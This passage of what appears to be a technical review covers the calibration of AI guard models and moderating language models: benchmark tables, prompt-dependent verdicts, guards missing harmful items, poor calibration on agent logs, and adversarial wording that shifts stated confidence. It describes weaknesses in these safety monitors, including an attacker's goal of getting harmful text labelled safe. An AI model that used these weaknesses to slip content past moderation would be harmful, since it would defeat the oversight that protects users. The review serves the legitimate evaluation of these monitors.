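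Temperature scaling multiplies the gap and contextual calibration shifts it. Platt scaling learns both a scale and a shift from labelled data (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). As long as the scale is positive, none of the three methods changes how a guard ranks inputs from least to most unsafe. A service could therefore get the same blocking decisions from the original scores by choosing another threshold.

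### Guard models since 2025

Newer guards are not reliably better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve existing guards and their own new guard, LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table gives averages for six of them. The cross-entropy penalizes confident errors most heavily, and a guard that always output 50% would score 0.69.

| Guard | Year | ECE | Cross-entropy |
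|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 2024 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 2024 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 2025 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 2025 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 2025 | 16.6% | 0.52 |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8B | 2026 | 8.8% | 0.33 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on both measures. Its cross-entropy is more than twice that of constant guessing, so some of its wrong answers must have had extremely large logit gaps. The ECE barely reflects the size of these gaps, because an error at 99% confidence adds almost as much to it as one at 99.9999%.

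These figures should not be compared with the 2024 averages, because the results depend too much on the measurement method. On the ToxicChat prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 14.5% in Liu and colleagues' test and 7.7% in the newer one.

LLaDA-Guard replaces the two verdict logits with two scores for the text itself. It hides some of the words and measures how well it can predict them, first assuming that the text is safe and then that it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods replaces the logit gap. Lek and colleagues show that this method classifies better than prompting the same network for a verdict, but they don't compare the calibration of the two methods. LLaDA-Guard's ECE was still 16.0% on OpenAI's dataset.

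A guard model's verdict on a response can also depend on the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. The share of responses flagged was higher with the unsafe prompt, by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 13 for Llama Guard 4 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

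*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. The guards' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 7.6% to 17.8%, below the general models' average of 20.5%. However, two of the guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively.

Temperature scaling worked much better here than it had in 2024. It cut the general models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, for instance from 16.9% to 3.7% for Gemma 2. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the two halves resembled each other, which may not hold when a service receives new kinds of text. Hu did not apply temperature scaling to the guards.

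Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that low confidence identifies the errors. Among the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo 2 had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%. Sending the least confident half of its answers to a person lowered the error rate on the rest only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Gemma 2 had a higher ECE, but its error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%.

The most demanding test used formats the guards had not been trained on. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gave guards logs of AI agents using tools, along with the rules to apply. Every public guard it tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 6.3% on ToxicChat and 49.2% on the agent logs.

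Their own guard, trained from that small Qwen3Guard, sees each case in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. An extra loss term pulls its confidence in one version towards the average probability it gives the correct label in the others, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. The average ECE on the three benchmarks was 30.0% without this term and 7.9% with it. Temperature scaling reached 18.5% and contextual calibration 15.3%. These figures may not be fully comparable, because they may come from separate training runs. Temperature scaling cannot change a label at a threshold of 50%, yet its F1 score on one benchmark differs by two points from that of the uncalibrated guard.

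Testing a guard model on an unfamiliar format differs from attacking it, because nobody has searched for the input that does the most damage. None of these three newer studies repeats the separate test on adversarial prompts, so the best evidence about such prompts still comes from tests of guard models from 2023 and 2024.

### Confidence that a model states in words

Many commercial language models do not provide their logits. A user can instead ask for a confidence score with the answer, such as "unsafe, 80%". In Hu's tests, this stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probability for all six general models, but it was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

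Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, examined how stated confidence responds to altered inputs. They tested question answering rather than moderation, mainly with Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. Alterations that other researchers designed only to cause errors lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. Alterations chosen to lower confidence had a larger effect. Two sets of changes to the wording of questions lowered the average by 6 and 8 points. They affected only 29% and 42% of the questions, but lowered confidence on those by about 18 points.

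The answers were less stable than the stated confidence. On one set of general-knowledge questions, misspellings changed 73% of the answers that Llama 3 8B had originally got right, but its average stated confidence fell only from 87% to 81%, so a user would have had little warning that the answers had become less reliable.

Much of this instability occurs without a clever attack. Adding random words to the instructions changed 45% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers on average but barely changed its confidence. Words chosen to lower its confidence changed 56% of them and lowered its confidence by 10 points on average and almost 30 in the worst case. Obadinma and Zhu report that most of the common defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

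The larger models GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B lost between 4 and 7 points on average. All these attacks were designed to make the model less certain. In content moderation, that would mainly send more work to human reviewers. An attacker with harmful text would instead want the model to label it "safe" with high confidence, and these experiments do not show how hard that is to achieve.

### Dropout in guard models

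None of the four guard studies compares the same guard with and without dropout, so they provide no evidence that dropout makes a guard's labels harder to flip or its confidence more accurate. The closest evidence comes from Caiado and Hahsler, who left dropout on at prediction time in other transformers and found that several lost much of their accuracy.

Unlike recalibration, averaging over dropout passes could change the order in which a guard ranks texts, because the result depends on how the gap varies from pass to pass rather than on a single gap. The new ranking could be better or worse. The risk of a worse ranking is greater if the underlying language model was trained without dropout, because its weights never adapted to missing units.

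Two experiments with other kinds of randomness had mixed results. Lek and colleagues found that LLaDA-Guard's calibration improved when it averaged over several random choices of hidden words instead of one. This resembles Monte Carlo dropout, but it hides words in the text and leaves the network intact. Hu generated five answers per item and used their agreement as the confidence score. For five of the six models, agreement was worse at ranking errors than either the token probability or the stated confidence. For the sixth, it was about as good as the stated confidence.
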